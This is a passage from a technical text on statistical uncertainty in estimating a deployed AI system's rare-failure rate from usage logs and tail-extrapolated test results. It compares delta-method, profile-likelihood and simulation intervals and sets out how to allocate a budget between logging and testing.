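The best-fitting estimate is nearly right at ten million queries only because it is lower than most of the posterior and ignores the spread, and these two errors almost cancel. Using the posterior mean instead looks cautious before deployment, but it makes a later record without failures seem more surprising than it is.

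## Delta-method intervals and how they compare with simulation

The delta method gives an approximate interval for R without any posterior draws. It replaces the formula for R with its tangent at the best-fitting values, which is a constant plus a weighted sum of errors, and the variance of that sum can be derived in a few lines of algebra. The resulting formula also shows how the interval would change with a longer log or more tests, whereas a simulation would have to be run again. However, the interval can be badly wrong when the errors are too large for the tangent to approximate the formula well.

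### The exact variance of R

Write each unknown as its posterior mean plus an error, $w_k=\bar w_k+\delta_k$ and $q_k=\bar q_k+\varepsilon_k$. Multiplying out the weighted sum gives

$$R=\sum_k\bar w_k\bar q_k+\sum_k\bar q_k\,\delta_k+\sum_k\bar w_k\,\varepsilon_k+\sum_k\delta_k\varepsilon_k .$$

If the posterior for the mix is independent of the posterior for the failure rates, the three sums that contain errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add. If the failure rates are also independent of one another, the result is

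$$\mathrm{Var}(R)=\underbrace{\sum_{j,k}\bar q_j\bar q_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(w_j,w_k)}_{\text{mix term}}+\underbrace{\sum_k\bar w_k^2\,\mathrm{Var}(q_k)}_{\text{tail term}}+\underbrace{\sum_k\mathrm{Var}(w_k)\,\mathrm{Var}(q_k)}_{\text{product term}} .$$

This formula is exact. The delta method drops the product term because the tangent includes each error separately but not their products.

In the running example with exponential tails, the product term is only 0.8% of the variance. It matters more when a category's share and failure rate are both poorly known. If a is the relative variance of the share and b that of the rate, the relative variance of their product is a + b + ab. If the 20 logged queries from category C came from only four users, a would be about 0.25. With b at 0.53, the product term ab would then be 15% of the variance of C's contribution.

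In the example, R has a mean of $3.3\times10^{-7}$ and an exact standard deviation of $2.5\times10^{-7}$. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard deviations gives an interval from $-1.6\times10^{-7}$ to $8.2\times10^{-7}$, which includes negative values even though a failure rate can't be negative. This happens because the interval assumes a symmetric, normal posterior, while the real one has a long upper tail. A better variance formula would not help, since the variance is already exact.

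The usual delta calculation also approximates the variance of each failure rate, as $q_k^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\ln q_k)$ at the best-fitting value. This gives R a standard deviation of $1.3\times10^{-7}$, about half the exact figure. Almost all of the shortfall comes from the tail formula rather than the product term. The formula is so curved that a linear approximation misses the large increases in $q_k$ that are consistent with the data.

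### The same calculation on a log scale

Taking the tangent of ln R instead solves the problem of negative limits, since any value of ln R corresponds to a positive R. A 1% change in $q_k$ changes R by $s_k$ per cent, where $s_k$ is the category's risk share. The slope of ln R is therefore $s_k$ with respect to $\ln q_k$ and $s_k/w_k$ with respect to $w_k$. The shares estimated from a log of M queries have covariances of about $-w_jw_k/M$ and variances of about $w_k(1-w_k)/M$. Combining these with the slopes gives

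$$\mathrm{Var}(\ln R)\approx\sum_k s_k^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\ln q_k)+\frac1M\left(\sum_k\frac{s_k^2}{w_k}-1\right).$$

The bracket is zero when all categories fail equally often. If pooling makes two failure rates dependent, the formula needs an extra term $2s_js_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(\ln q_j,\ln q_k)$ for that pair.

For the running example, the tail part is

$$0.043^2\times2.39+0.473^2\times1.18+0.483^2\times0.49\approx0.383,$$

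and the mix part is (119 − 1)/10,000, or about 0.012. The total of 0.395 gives a standard deviation of 0.63 for ln R, which makes R uncertain by a factor of 3.4 in each direction. The table compares the resulting intervals with the simulation. Its last column is the posterior probability, estimated from the simulated quantiles, that R exceeds the upper limit.

| Method | 95% interval for R, in units of $10^{-7}$ | Chance that R is above it |
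|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.78 to 9.6 | 2.5% |
| Delta method, log scale | 0.60 to 7.1 | about 7% |
| Delta method, natural scale | −0.48 to 4.6 | about 20% |
| Exact variance, normal shape | −1.6 to 8.2 | about 4% |

The log-scale interval has almost the right width, but the whole interval is too low. Its upper limit is 11.7 times its lower limit, compared with 12.3 times in the simulation. As seen in the simulation, one high failure rate is enough to raise R, so the posterior for ln R is centred above the logarithm of the best-fitting estimate.

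Adding the second-order terms of the Taylor series corrects most of this. For independent failure rates,

$$\mathrm{E}[\ln R]\approx\ln\hat R+\frac12\sum_k s_k(1-s_k)\,\mathrm{Var}(\ln q_k).$$

In the example, the correction is 0.26, which raises the centre by 29% and moves the interval to between $0.78\times10^{-7}$ and $9.2\times10^{-7}$. The correction is zero when all the risk comes from a single category and largest when it is spread across several uncertain categories.

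### A check against an exact posterior

Category C alone can be checked without simulation. If the share of test queries above the threshold is fixed at exactly 5% and the tail is exponential, the decay rate has a Gamma posterior with shape 100. Because the failure rate always falls as the decay rate rises, quantiles of the decay rate convert directly into quantiles of the failure rate. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of exceedances, with the best-fitting rate kept at $5\times10^{-5}$.

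| Exceedances | Exact 95% interval for $q_C$, in units of $10^{-5}$ | Delta method, log scale | Delta method, natural scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.037 to 182 | 0.069 to 362 | −16 to 26 |
| 100 | 1.2 to 18 | 1.3 to 19 | −1.8 to 12 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 to 7.6 | 3.3 to 7.7 | 2.9 to 7.1 |
| 10,000 | 4.4 to 5.7 | 4.4 to 5.7 | 4.3 to 5.7 |

With 100 exceedances, the log-scale limits are each about 7% too high, which is negligible when the upper limit is fifteen times the lower one. The natural-scale interval misses a third of the range above zero. With ten exceedances, the log-scale upper limit is twice the exact one, and the natural-scale upper limit is a seventh of it.

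The log-scale interval errs on the cautious side here, whereas for R as a whole it did not. A Gamma distribution has a longer tail towards high decay rates, which mean low failure rates, so a symmetric interval for ln q extends too far upwards. For R, the upward shift from combining categories outweighs this effect. An assessor who has checked the delta method on one category therefore can't assume that it errs in the same direction for R.

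### Why the methods agree when data are plentiful

The convergence in the table follows from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Under regularity conditions, as data accumulate, the posterior for a fixed set of parameters approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, with variance given by the curvature of the likelihood. The prior stops mattering, provided it gives some weight to values near the truth. The posterior also becomes so narrow that any smooth function is nearly linear across it, so replacing the function with its tangent barely changes the interval, and neither does working on the log scale instead of the natural scale.

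The theorem does not automatically cover extrapolated tails, because the generalized Pareto form is only an approximation at any real threshold and, when the shape is negative, the highest possible score depends on the unknown parameters. In *Asymptotic theory for Bayesian inference and prediction*, Dombry, Padoan and Rizzelli (2023) proved a version for this case. It requires a shape above −1/2 and a number of exceedances that keeps growing while becoming a smaller fraction of the sample. Common priors, including the Jeffreys prior, satisfy its conditions. They also proved a "Bayesian delta method", which extends the normal approximation from the tail parameters to extreme quantiles, the levels that scores exceed with a given small probability.

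For extreme quantiles, their result requires the extrapolation distance $L$ to be small relative to $\sqrt r$, where $r$ is the number of exceedances. With 100 exceedances, $L/\sqrt r$ is 0.69 in category C, 1.08 in B and 1.54 in A, so no category comes close to meeting this condition. The delta method still works for the exponential tail in C because taking logs makes the formula linear in the decay rate.

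The requirement for a failure rate is stricter when the tail's shape is unknown, because the standard deviation of ln q then grows roughly as $L^2/(2\sqrt r)$, by the earlier variance formula. In C, this standard deviation is 1.8 with 100 exceedances. Reducing it to 0.2 would take about 8,400 exceedances, or 168,000 test queries if the same share of queries exceeded the threshold.

Dombry and colleagues' guarantee of correct coverage also assumes that the error from the generalized Pareto approximation becomes negligible compared with the sampling error. The delta method and the simulation both rely on the fitted form, so agreement between them is not evidence that the form is right.

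### Where the tangent fails

With a free shape, the approximate variance of ln q was 24 in category B. Taken literally, this makes B's failure rate uncertain by a factor of about 15,000 in each direction. In category A, the variance was 110, which would put the upper limit for the failure probability at about 8. This impossible value can arise because a log scale prevents negative limits but not limits above one. Variances this large indicate that the tangent approximation has failed, so they should not be reported as measurements of uncertainty.

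B's failure rate can fall much further than it can rise when the shape changes, and no single variance can describe both changes.

The delta method also fails for R when the shape is free, because its formula fixes the risk shares at their best-fitting values. If A's shape is 0.1 rather than zero, R rises nearly twelvefold because A then accounts for most of the risk, but the tangent gives a rise of only 27%. Simulation avoids this error by recalculating the shares in every draw, although its answer still depends heavily on the prior for the shape.

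Bounded tails cause a different problem for the delta method. If the fitted shape in A were −0.1, the estimated failure rate and its slope would both be zero. The natural-scale interval for A would be zero plus or minus zero, and the log-scale interval would not exist. Posterior draws preserve the remaining uncertainty. If each shape has a normal posterior with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, and the other tail parameter is fixed at its estimate, the failure rate is exactly zero in 24% of the draws for A, 15% for B and 4% for C. The other draws give positive rates, some of them high.

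The same problem affects the mix when a category has no logged queries, as with the hypothetical category D, and the assessor uses the raw counts. With a flat prior, the exact 95% interval for D's share runs from 0.00025% to 0.037%. The delta method gives −0.010% to 0.030% on the natural scale and 0.0014% to 0.071% on the log scale. Neither is a good approximation, because a posterior based on no observations is far from normal on either scale.

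### How often such intervals contain the truth

The comparisons so far have used the posterior as the standard. Statisticians who study extremes more often simulate many datasets from a known distribution and count how often each method's interval contains the true value. Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, did this for the problem of predicting the hottest day in a century from 20 summers of daily temperatures. They fitted a generalized Pareto tail to the highest 20, 40 or 60 of the 1,800 independent observations in each simulated dataset. The targets were the mean and the median of the highest of 9,000 observations, and the level that one observation in 9,000 exceeds.

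The true value should exceed a nominal 5% upper limit in 5% of datasets. With natural-scale delta intervals (called Wald intervals in the paper), it exceeded the limit in about 30%. Calculating the interval for the logarithm of the target lowered this only to between 20% and 30%. Belzile and Davison concluded that such intervals "should never be used" for the risk measures they studied.

Their extrapolation was no more extreme than the one in the running example. They extrapolated a hundredfold, from the top 20 of 1,800 observations to a level that one in 9,000 exceeds, so $L/\sqrt r$ is about 1.0, close to its value in B. However, they were estimating levels, whereas an assessor needs the probability of passing a fixed level, for which a log scale is more natural. They did estimate such a probability for floods in Venice, the yearly chance that the sea rises above the 194 cm it reached in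 1966. The delta intervals there, calculated on a logit scale that is almost the same as a log scale for small probabilities, were only somewhat wider than the alternatives. This is a single record and the true probability is unknown, so it can't show that the log scale is safe, but it does suggest that the damning result for levels doesn't fully apply to probabilities.

The main alternative was the profile likelihood. For each value of the target, the analyst finds the best-fitting values of all the other parameters. The 95% interval contains every target value whose best fit has a log-likelihood within 1.92 of the overall maximum. The interval can be lopsided, and it is the same whether the analyst works with the target or its logarithm. For category C with an exponential tail, it runs from $1.2\times10^{-5}$ to $1.8\times10^{-4}$, nearly identical to the exact posterior interval.

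Profile intervals usually had good two-sided coverage in the simulations, but the true value lay above the upper limit up to twice as often as it should have, and sometimes more. Errors in the two directions partly cancelled in the two-sided figure, so that figure is a poor guide when only the upper limit matters. One reason the upper limit was too low so often is that maximum likelihood tends to underestimate the shape, and therefore the risk, when there are 60 exceedances or fewer. A small-sample correction to the likelihood worked very well with 60 exceedances but made the intervals about 25% wider. With 20 exceedances, the corrected intervals were nearly twice as wide as the profile intervals and tended to be too cautious.

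Daily rainfall in coastal Venezuela shows how lopsided the intervals can be. From 142 exceedances, Belzile and Davison estimated a median 50-year maximum of 148 mm, with a 95% profile interval from 109 to 247 mm, which extends two and a half times as far above the estimate as below it. The data stop just before a storm in December 1999 that brought 410 mm in one day. An earlier analysis of annual maxima up to 1998 had implied that such an event would occur about once in 18 million years. That error came from the model, and a different type of interval would not have corrected it.

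Other work on extreme quantiles reaches similar conclusions. *Automated, Efficient, and Practical Extreme Value Analysis with Environmental Applications* (2016) compares delta-method and profile-likelihood intervals for 250-year sea levels and finds the asymmetric profile intervals especially useful so far into the tail. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) also considers the bootstrap, which refits the model to resampled data. According to that paper, profile likelihood gives the most conservative upper limit, the delta method takes the least computation, and the bootstrap's upper limit is sometimes too low.

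Bayesian intervals have had less testing of this kind. *Quasi-conjugate Bayes estimates for GPD parameters and application to heavy tails modelling* (2011) checked 90% credible intervals on simulated data, using from 5 to 495 of the highest observations. For data from a Fréchet distribution, a standard heavy-tailed model, coverage was very accurate for both the shape and the extreme quantile. For log-gamma data, it was good for the quantile but not for the shape. An error in the scale can offset an error in the shape and keep the quantile accurate, but it does so less reliably as the extrapolation gets longer. If the coverage rates come from the 100 datasets used for the paper's average intervals, each has a standard error of about three percentage points.

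### The method of moments in software reliability

Software engineers call the same calculation the method of moments. In *Software Reliability Estimation under Uncertainty*, Goševa-Popstojanova and Kamavaram applied it to programs made of several components. In their model, the operational profile determines how often control passes from one component to another, and each component has a probability of working correctly. They expanded the system's reliability as a Taylor series around the means of these quantities, then calculated the reliability's mean and variance, accounting for the negative correlations between transition probabilities that must sum to one.

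In a ten-component example, the delta method, a first-order expansion, gave a variance of 0.0213. Adding second-order terms lowered the variance by about a fifth, to 0.0173, and barely changed the mean, which went from 0.830 to 0.832. The paper gives no simulated variance for this example, so it does not show how much error remains in the second-order estimate.

For a three-component program from the European Space Agency, the two expansions gave identical results. Goševa-Popstojanova and Kamavaram attributed this to the reliability formula being linear. The formula is linear in each quantity separately, but it multiplies the quantities together, as R multiplies shares by failure rates. Their second-order variance omits every product of two variances, so the agreement is not evidence that those products are negligible. If the inputs are treated as independent, the exact variance calculated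 from their published means and variances for one version of the program is about 2% higher, so the omission is harmless there, as it is in the running example.

The method of moments needs only the inputs' means, variances and sometimes higher moments, and it has no simulation error. Monte Carlo simulation needs a full distribution for every input, but its accuracy improves with more draws. The method of moments becomes more accurate only with higher-order terms, which quickly become unmanageable. *Uncertainty analysis in software reliability of component-based systems* (Kamavaram, 2004) lists data requirements and scalability among the criteria for choosing between the two methods. An assessor who has fitted the tails and counted each category's share of a deployment log already has the distributions that simulation needs, so the data requirement is no obstacle here.

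### Fixed weights and binomial variances

Some evaluations of AI systems use a simpler relative of these formulas, with fixed weights and a binomial variance for each group of test queries. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks on Google's Gemini models. They scored each classifier by a weighted average of its error rates on several test groups. For a classifier built on a language model, they calculated the variance as

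$$\mathrm{Var}\approx\sum_g\left(\frac{w_g}{\sum_{h}w_{h}}\right)^2\frac{\hat p_g(1-\hat p_g)}{n_g},$$

where $\hat p_g$ is the error rate on the $n_g$ queries in group g. The interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, with any negative limit raised to zero.

Fixed weights are correct in that setting because they express how much each kind of error matters to the developers, not how often each kind of query arrives. An assessor who used the same formula to estimate a deployed failure rate would omit the mix term and treat the failure rate of any group without observed failures as perfectly known. For example, the 2,000 test queries in category C, which almost certainly produced no failures, would add zero to both the estimate and its variance.

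Raising a negative lower limit to zero removes the impossible values but does not change the upper limit. In the running example, the natural-scale interval would then run from zero to $4.6\times10^{-7}$, and R would still have a 20% chance of exceeding the upper limit.

For a combined system, in which a cheap classifier passes uncertain cases to a language model, Kramár and colleagues did something more useful. They kept the upward and downward margins of each part separate and combined each set as the square root of a sum of squares. The same idea works for R. Let $u_k$ and $d_k$ be the distances from $w_kq_k$ to the upper and lower ends of its own log-scale interval. The interval for R then runs from

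$$\hat R-\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k d_k^2}\qquad\text{to}\qquad \hat R+\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k u_k^2}.$$

The lower limit can't be negative, because each $d_k$ is smaller than the contribution it belongs to. In the running example, the interval is $0.92\times10^{-7}$ to $10.2\times10^{-7}$. Both limits are closer to the simulated ones than those from the uncorrected log-scale delta method, though the lower limit is only slightly closer. The method ignores the small correlations between the shares, and one example can't establish its coverage. With a free shape, the margins for each category would be as unreliable as the tangents used to calculate them, and the assessor would have to simulate.

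## How much each source contributes at a given sample size

If the interval for R is too wide to support a decision, the assessor can collect a longer usage log, run more tests, or do both. Which of these helps depends on how much of the variance comes from the mix and how much from the tails. The law of total variance divides it into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R)=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{E}[R\mid w]\big)+\mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(R\mid w)\big].$$

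The first part is the variance of $\mathrm{E}[R\mid w]$, the mean of $R$ given the mix. The second is the average variance that would remain if the assessor learned the true mix. When the posteriors for the mix and the failure rates are independent, the first part is the mix term of the exact variance formula, and the second is the tail term plus the product term. Conditioning on the failure rates instead makes the first part the tail term and the second part the mix term plus the product term.

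The product term belongs to neither source alone. On average, learning the true mix removes only the mix term, because a dangerous category's share may turn out larger than expected, which makes uncertainty about its failure rate matter more. Reporting the product term separately is clearest. An assessor who wants a range for the mix's contribution can give the mix term as the lower figure and the mix term plus the product term as the upper one. In the running example with exponential tails and 10,000 logged queries, the mix term is 1.4% of the variance of R, the product term 0.8% and the tail term 97.8%.

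Simulation gives the same split if the assessor fixes one source at a time. The assessor runs it once with everything varying, once with the failure rates fixed at their posterior means, and once with the mix fixed at its posterior mean. The last two runs give the mix and tail terms respectively, and subtracting both from the total gives the product term. The fixed values have to be posterior means. In the example, fixing the failure rates at their best-fitting values instead would make the mix term 38% too small.

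This works because R is linear in each factor separately. Its logarithm is not, so the assessor should use paired draws for ln R instead. Each pair combines one draw of the mix with two independent draws of the failure rates. The two values of ln R share only the mix, so their covariance over many pairs equals $\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{E}[\ln R\mid w])$. Sharing the failure rates and redrawing the mix gives the corresponding figure for the tails.

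### Why the scale changes the answer

The table compares the split on the natural and log scales, for the original log and for a 500-query log with the same proportions. The 500-query log contains only one query from category C. The natural-scale rows use a flat prior on the mix. The log-scale rows use the delta method, which has no product term.

| Logged queries | Scale | Mix | Tails | Product |
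|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | R | 1.4% | 97.8% | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | ln R | 3% | 97% | none |
| 500 | R | 23% | 64% | 13% |
| 500 | ln R | 38% | 62% | none |

The gap at 500 queries arises because the variance of R depends mostly on its largest possible values, which come from draws with very high failure rates, whereas on a log scale doubling R counts no more than halving it. The prior doesn't explain the gap, since using the same prior on the log scale would change the 38% only to 39%.

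Results on the two scales can differ far more than this. Suppose one category carries all the risk, and the logarithms of its share and failure rate are independent and normal, with variances of 1 and 3.4. A single logged query would give roughly the first variance, and the second is the variance for C when the tail's shape is unknown. The mix then contributes 23% of the variance of ln R. On the natural scale, the mix contributes 2% of the variance, the failure rate 36%, and the product of the two errors 62%.

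The natural scale suits questions about the variance of the number of incidents, while the log scale suits questions about how many times higher R might be than the estimate. Percentages of variance exaggerate what an assessor would gain by removing a small source. With 10,000 logged queries, learning the mix exactly would lower the ratio of the upper 95% limit to the central estimate by only 2%. With 500 logged queries, it would lower the ratio from 4.7 to 3.4.

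### Comparing a count with 1/Var(ln q)

When category k carries nearly all the risk, the log-scale formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{Var}(\ln R)\approx\frac{1}{m_k}+\mathrm{Var}(\ln q_k).$$

The deployment mix and the category's tail contribute equally when the number of logged queries in the category is $1/\mathrm{Var}(\ln q_k)$. For category C with an exponential tail, the variance is 0.49, so the break-even count is about two queries. If the tail's shape is unknown and the variance is 3.4, the break-even count is 0.3, so even one logged query makes the mix the smaller source. Keeping the mix below a tenth of the total variance takes nine times the break-even count, which is about 18 queries for C with an exponential tail, and the example log has 20.

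When several categories matter, each one's contribution has to be multiplied by the square of its risk share.

| Category | Squared risk share | From its share of queries | From its failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.002 | under 0.000001 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.224 | 0.0002 | 0.265 |
| C | 0.233 | 0.0117 | 0.114 |

The two columns sum to 0.012 and 0.383, the mix and tail parts found earlier. The breakdown by category is useful for planning tests. B and C carry almost equal risk, but uncertainty about B's failure rate alone accounts for 67% of the log variance because the extrapolation in B is longer.

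By the same formula, the mix and the tails contribute equally at about 310 logged queries. But a log that short would contain 0.6 queries from C on average, and there is a 54% chance it would contain none, in which case the delta method fails, as it did for category D. The break-even figure roughly indicates how small a log must be before the mix dominates, but an assessor can't use it to find the split for an actual log of 310 queries.

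The count in this rule must be the effective number of independent queries. If C's 20 queries came from four users who sent five each, uncertainty about the mix would contribute 13% of the log variance instead of 3%.

### When the same queries supply both estimates

Suppose the assessor labels N deployed queries by category and also records which of them failed. Category k then has about $Nw_k$ queries, and its estimated failure rate has a variance of $q_k(1-q_k)/(Nw_k)$. Leaving out the small product term, the two sources contribute

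$$\text{mix}=\frac1N\Big(\sum_k w_kq_k^2-R^2\Big),\qquad \text{tail}=\frac1N\Big(R-\sum_k w_kq_k^2\Big).$$

The two variance contributions add up to $R(1-R)/N$, the usual variance of a proportion. This is a useful check, because with shared data the estimate of $R$ is the number of failures divided by $N$, however the assessor draws the categories.

Let $q_{\max}$ be the highest category failure rate. For every category, $q_k^2\le q_{\max}q_k$, so $\sum_k w_kq_k^2\le q_{\max}R$. The mix part is therefore at most $q_{\max}R/N$, the tail part is at least $(1-q_{\max})R/N$, and

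$$\frac{\text{mix}}{\text{tail}}\le\frac{q_{\max}}{1-q_{\max}} .$$

Keeping the $R^2$ in the first expression gives a slightly tighter limit, $(q_{\max}-R)/(1-q_{\max})$. The ratio reaches this limit when every category either never fails or fails at the rate $q_{\max}$.

If an assessor counts $x_k$ failures in a rarely failing category, the relative variance of its estimated failure rate is about $1/x_k$. The relative variance of its estimated share is about $1/m_k$, where $m_k$ is the number of queries in the category. When both estimates use the same data, the failures are a subset of those queries, so $x_k$ can't exceed $m_k$. For rare failures $x_k$ is far smaller, so the failure rate contributes much more relative variance than the share.

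With the failure rates in the running example, the mix would contribute less than 1/20,000 as much variance as the tails. This helps little in practice, because the assessor would need about five million queries to expect even one failure. The bound is also weak when errors are common. The GPT-4o scores from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give error rates of 9.1% on yes/no questions and 44.8% on reading questions. With nine yes/no questions for every reading question, the mix contributes about 10% of the variance.

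Pietrantuono and colleagues' web-service example has shared data of this kind. They do not report a variance split, but it can be calculated from their published Dirichlet and Beta parameters.

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Mix | $1.18\times10^{-9}$ | 0.19% |
| Failure rates | $6.17\times10^{-7}$ | 99.65% |
| Product | $0.97\times10^{-9}$ | 0.16% |

The highest expected failure rate is 3 in 302, so under the bound the mix contributes at most 1.0% as much variance as the failure rates do. Because of the flat priors, these posteriors differ slightly from the raw proportions in the proof, but the result is well inside the limit.

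The main numerical example in this paper about uncertainty in the operational profile is therefore a case in which sampling error in the profile hardly matters. An incorrect profile can still matter. In the same example, the assessor was certain before deployment that category 5 would receive 5% of requests, or about 200 of the first 4,000, but it received 400. Replacing the whole assumed profile with the observed one lowered the expected failure rate by nearly five times the standard deviation due to the mix, but this was only a fifth of the total standard deviation. Swapping the most and least reliable categories moved the expected rate by more than three total standard deviations. The variance split covers only the sampling error in a measured profile, so it doesn't allow for either mistake.

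### What breaks the bound

The proof applies only when the log and the tests are the same queries. If the web service's mix were still estimated from 4,000 logged requests but testers ran 400,000 more tests in the same proportions, uncertainty about the mix would contribute 16% of the variance. The two sources would contribute equally at about 2.1 million tests, or 525 for every logged request.

Testing dangerous categories more heavily than their share of traffic has the same effect with far fewer tests. A million tests in category C would produce about 50 failures at the estimated rate. With only 20 logged queries from C, the relative variance of its share would be 1/20 and that of its failure rate 1/50, so the mix would account for 71% of the uncertainty about C's contribution. Oversampling still reduces the total uncertainty, but the next improvement should come from a larger log.

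The bound can also fail when testers measure failure probabilities instead of counting failures. If every query in C had the same elicitation probability, the testers could learn $q_C$ by measuring one query precisely enough, and all the remaining uncertainty about C would come from its share. More realistically, if independent measurements gave each category's failure rate with a standard error of 10%, the mix would account for 72% of the variance of ln R with the original log of 10,000.

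Extrapolating from risk scores does not usually make uncertainty about the mix important. If the assessor scored the logged queries rather than separate test queries, and fitted an exponential tail to the highest 5% of scores, the ratio of mix variance to tail variance in a single rare category would be about $0.05/(1+L^2)$. For C that is 0.1%, which is higher than the ratio for counted failures but still negligible. The mix matters in the running example only because the testers ran 2,000 queries in C while the log contained 20.

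### Two-phase sampling

Survey statisticians call this arrangement two-phase or double sampling. According to *Optimum Allocation for Adaptive Multi-Wave Sampling in R* (2021), Neyman introduced it in 1938 for surveys in which some variables are expensive to collect and others are cheap. His example was family spending on food, which takes a long interview to measure. Surveyors first ask a large random sample of families a short question to find how many fall into each group, then interview a few families from each group. In estimates of failure rates, the usage log corresponds to the short question and testing corresponds to the interview.

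Ekman (2026), in *CPU Simulation Using Two-Phase Stratified Sampling*, gives the variance of such an estimate, following a textbook by Cochran. In the notation used here, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R)\approx\frac1M\sum_k w_k(q_k-R)^2+\sum_k w_k^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat q_k),$$

which is the natural-scale delta variance again. Ekman used the method to predict how fast a processor design would run a program by simulating only short stretches of the program in detail. With 20 stretches per program, the largest error was 60% when a standard technique chose them and 3% with a two-phase design.

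Ekman also gives a version whose first term is the variance of the whole population divided by M. That term includes variation within the groups as well as between them, so it overstates the first phase's contribution. The excess may be tolerable for processor speeds, but not for rare failures. In the running example, the first term would be about 41,000 times too large, and its square root would be 22 times R. An assessor who borrows a formula from this literature needs the version with $(q_k-R)^2$.

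The advice that the first phase becomes negligible once its sample is much larger than the second phase's is also only a rough guide. In the running example, the mix contributes only 3% of the log variance even though the log is less than twice the size of the test set. If the failure rates were estimated precisely, the mix could contribute most of the variance even with a log many times larger than the test set.

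In Neyman's design, the second sample is drawn from the first, so the detailed measurements describe real members of the population. Testers often invent their queries. Drawing them from the log, where privacy rules permit, would remove one reason to doubt that a failure rate measured in testing applies in deployment. But the log has only 20 queries for category C, so testers would still have to write most of the queries for that category.

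### Input uncertainty in stochastic simulation

Engineers who simulate queues, factories and hospitals face a similar choice. They estimate the inputs, such as the times between patients' arrivals, from limited real-world data, and the randomness of the simulation runs adds a second error. Xie, Nelson and Barton (2020), in *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation*, note that more computing reduces only the second error. They split the variance between the two sources so that a decision-maker can tell whether more simulation alone would reduce the uncertainty enough. Testing an AI system resembles running the simulation, and the usage log corresponds to the real-world data.

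They also cite earlier work in which errors in the inputs were much larger than the simulation error, the reverse of the running example. This is probably because engineers can often rerun a queue simulation with little compute until they know the queue's average behaviour very well. That work matches the case of precisely measured rates, but testers of catastrophic failures can seldom measure rates so precisely.

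Xie, Li and colleagues (2019), in *A Nonparametric Bayesian Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Stochastic Simulation*, derive a Bayesian version of the split. They draw B possible input distributions from the posterior and run the simulation $n_b$ times for draw b. If $\mu_b$ is the true average output for that draw and $\sigma_b^2$ the variance of a single run, the total variance of the simulated averages is

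$$\mathrm{Var}(\mu_b)+\mathrm{E}\left[\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n_b}\right].$$

One estimate of the first term is the variance of the simulated averages across the draws. Those averages also contain simulation noise, so with few runs per draw their variance estimates the total rather than the input part alone. Subtracting the estimated second term corrects this. The same correction applies when an assessor estimates an average elicitation probability from a handful of simulated queries in each posterior draw.

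The analogy is limited because simulation noise is pure chance, which more computing always removes. More tests reduce the sampling error in a fitted tail, but they can't correct a wrong tail formula.

### Dividing a budget between logging and testing

Suppose logging and labelling one query costs $c_L$, and writing, running and scoring one test query costs $c_T$. Let $n_k$ be the number of tests in category k, and let $v_k=n_k\,\mathrm{Var}(\ln q_k)$, which stays roughly constant as the number of tests changes. With $G=\sum_k s_k^2/w_k-1$, the variance to minimise is

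$$\mathrm{Var}(\ln R)\approx\frac GM+\sum_k\frac{s_k^2v_k}{n_k},\qquad\text{subject to}\quad c_LM+c_T\sum_kn_k=\text{budget}.$$

At the best allocation, an extra unit of money reduces the variance equally wherever the assessor spends it. Otherwise, moving money from one place to another would help. An extra logged query reduces the variance by about $G/M^2$ and an extra test in category k by about $s_k^2v_k/n_k^2$, so

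$$\frac{G}{c_LM^2}=\frac{s_k^2v_k}{c_Tn_k^2}\quad\text{for every }k,$$

which gives

$$M\propto\sqrt{\frac{G}{c_L}},\qquad n_k\propto s_k\sqrt{\frac{v_k}{c_T}} .$$

The rule for the tests is a form of Neyman allocation. *Efficient estimation of weighted treatment effects under two-phase sampling* (2025) derives Neyman allocation in the same way for medical and social studies, by minimising variance under a cost limit. Running the same number of tests in each category, as in the running example, is best only if $s_k\sqrt{v_k}$ is the same for every category.

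| Category | Risk share $s_k$ | $v_k$ | $s_k\sqrt{v_k}$ | Best use of 6,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 4,780 | 3.0 | 440 |
| B | 47% | 2,360 | 23.0 | 3,360 |
| C | 48% | 970 | 15.1 | 2,200 |

Moving the tests in this way lowers the tail variance from 0.383 to 0.281 at no extra cost.

The split of the budget between logging and testing is optimal when each source's share of the log variance equals its share of the spending. If the mix supplies 3% of the variance and logging takes 20% of the budget, the assessor should move money from logging to testing.

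Suppose a test costs 100 times as much as a logged query. The example's 10,000 logged queries and 6,000 tests then cost the same as 610,000 logged queries. The lowest variance possible on that budget is 0.292, with about 15,700 logged queries and 5,940 tests. Keeping the original numbers of each and only reallocating the tests among categories gives 0.293, so almost all the improvement comes from the reallocation. If a test and a logged query cost the same, the best split spends 21% of the budget on logging.

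Small mistakes in the allocation raise the variance only slightly. The paper *optimal dynamic sample allocation among strata* cites Cochran for the point that the optimum is quite flat. In the equal-cost case, spending twice the ideal amount on the log raises the variance by 18%, and spending half the ideal amount raises it by 12%.

A more serious problem is that the formula depends on the risk shares and extrapolation distances, which the assessor is trying to estimate. The usual remedy is to test in stages. *Optimal two-phase sampling designs for generalized raking estimators* (2025) describes designs that split the second phase into waves, so that each wave's results guide the next. These designs also let the researcher subdivide a group whose members turn out to differ. An assessor might divide a third of the tests evenly among the categories, refit the tails, and use the updated values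 to allocate the rest.

If the tail shapes are unknown, the variance formulas behind the allocation are unreliable. The assessor can instead simulate future test results from the current posterior, refit the model to each simulated dataset, and compare the average width of the intervals under different allocations. The risk of following the simple formula is greatest in category A, which receives only 440 of the 6,000 tests and so yields about 22 exceedances. A shape of 0.1 would make A the largest source of risk, but with 22 exceedances the standard error of the shape is about 0.2.

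## Which source dominates as sample sizes grow

A variance split describes the data an assessor already has. As more data arrive, the balance can tip towards the mix or towards the tails, depending on which data grow. The log-scale formula keeps the two parts separate:

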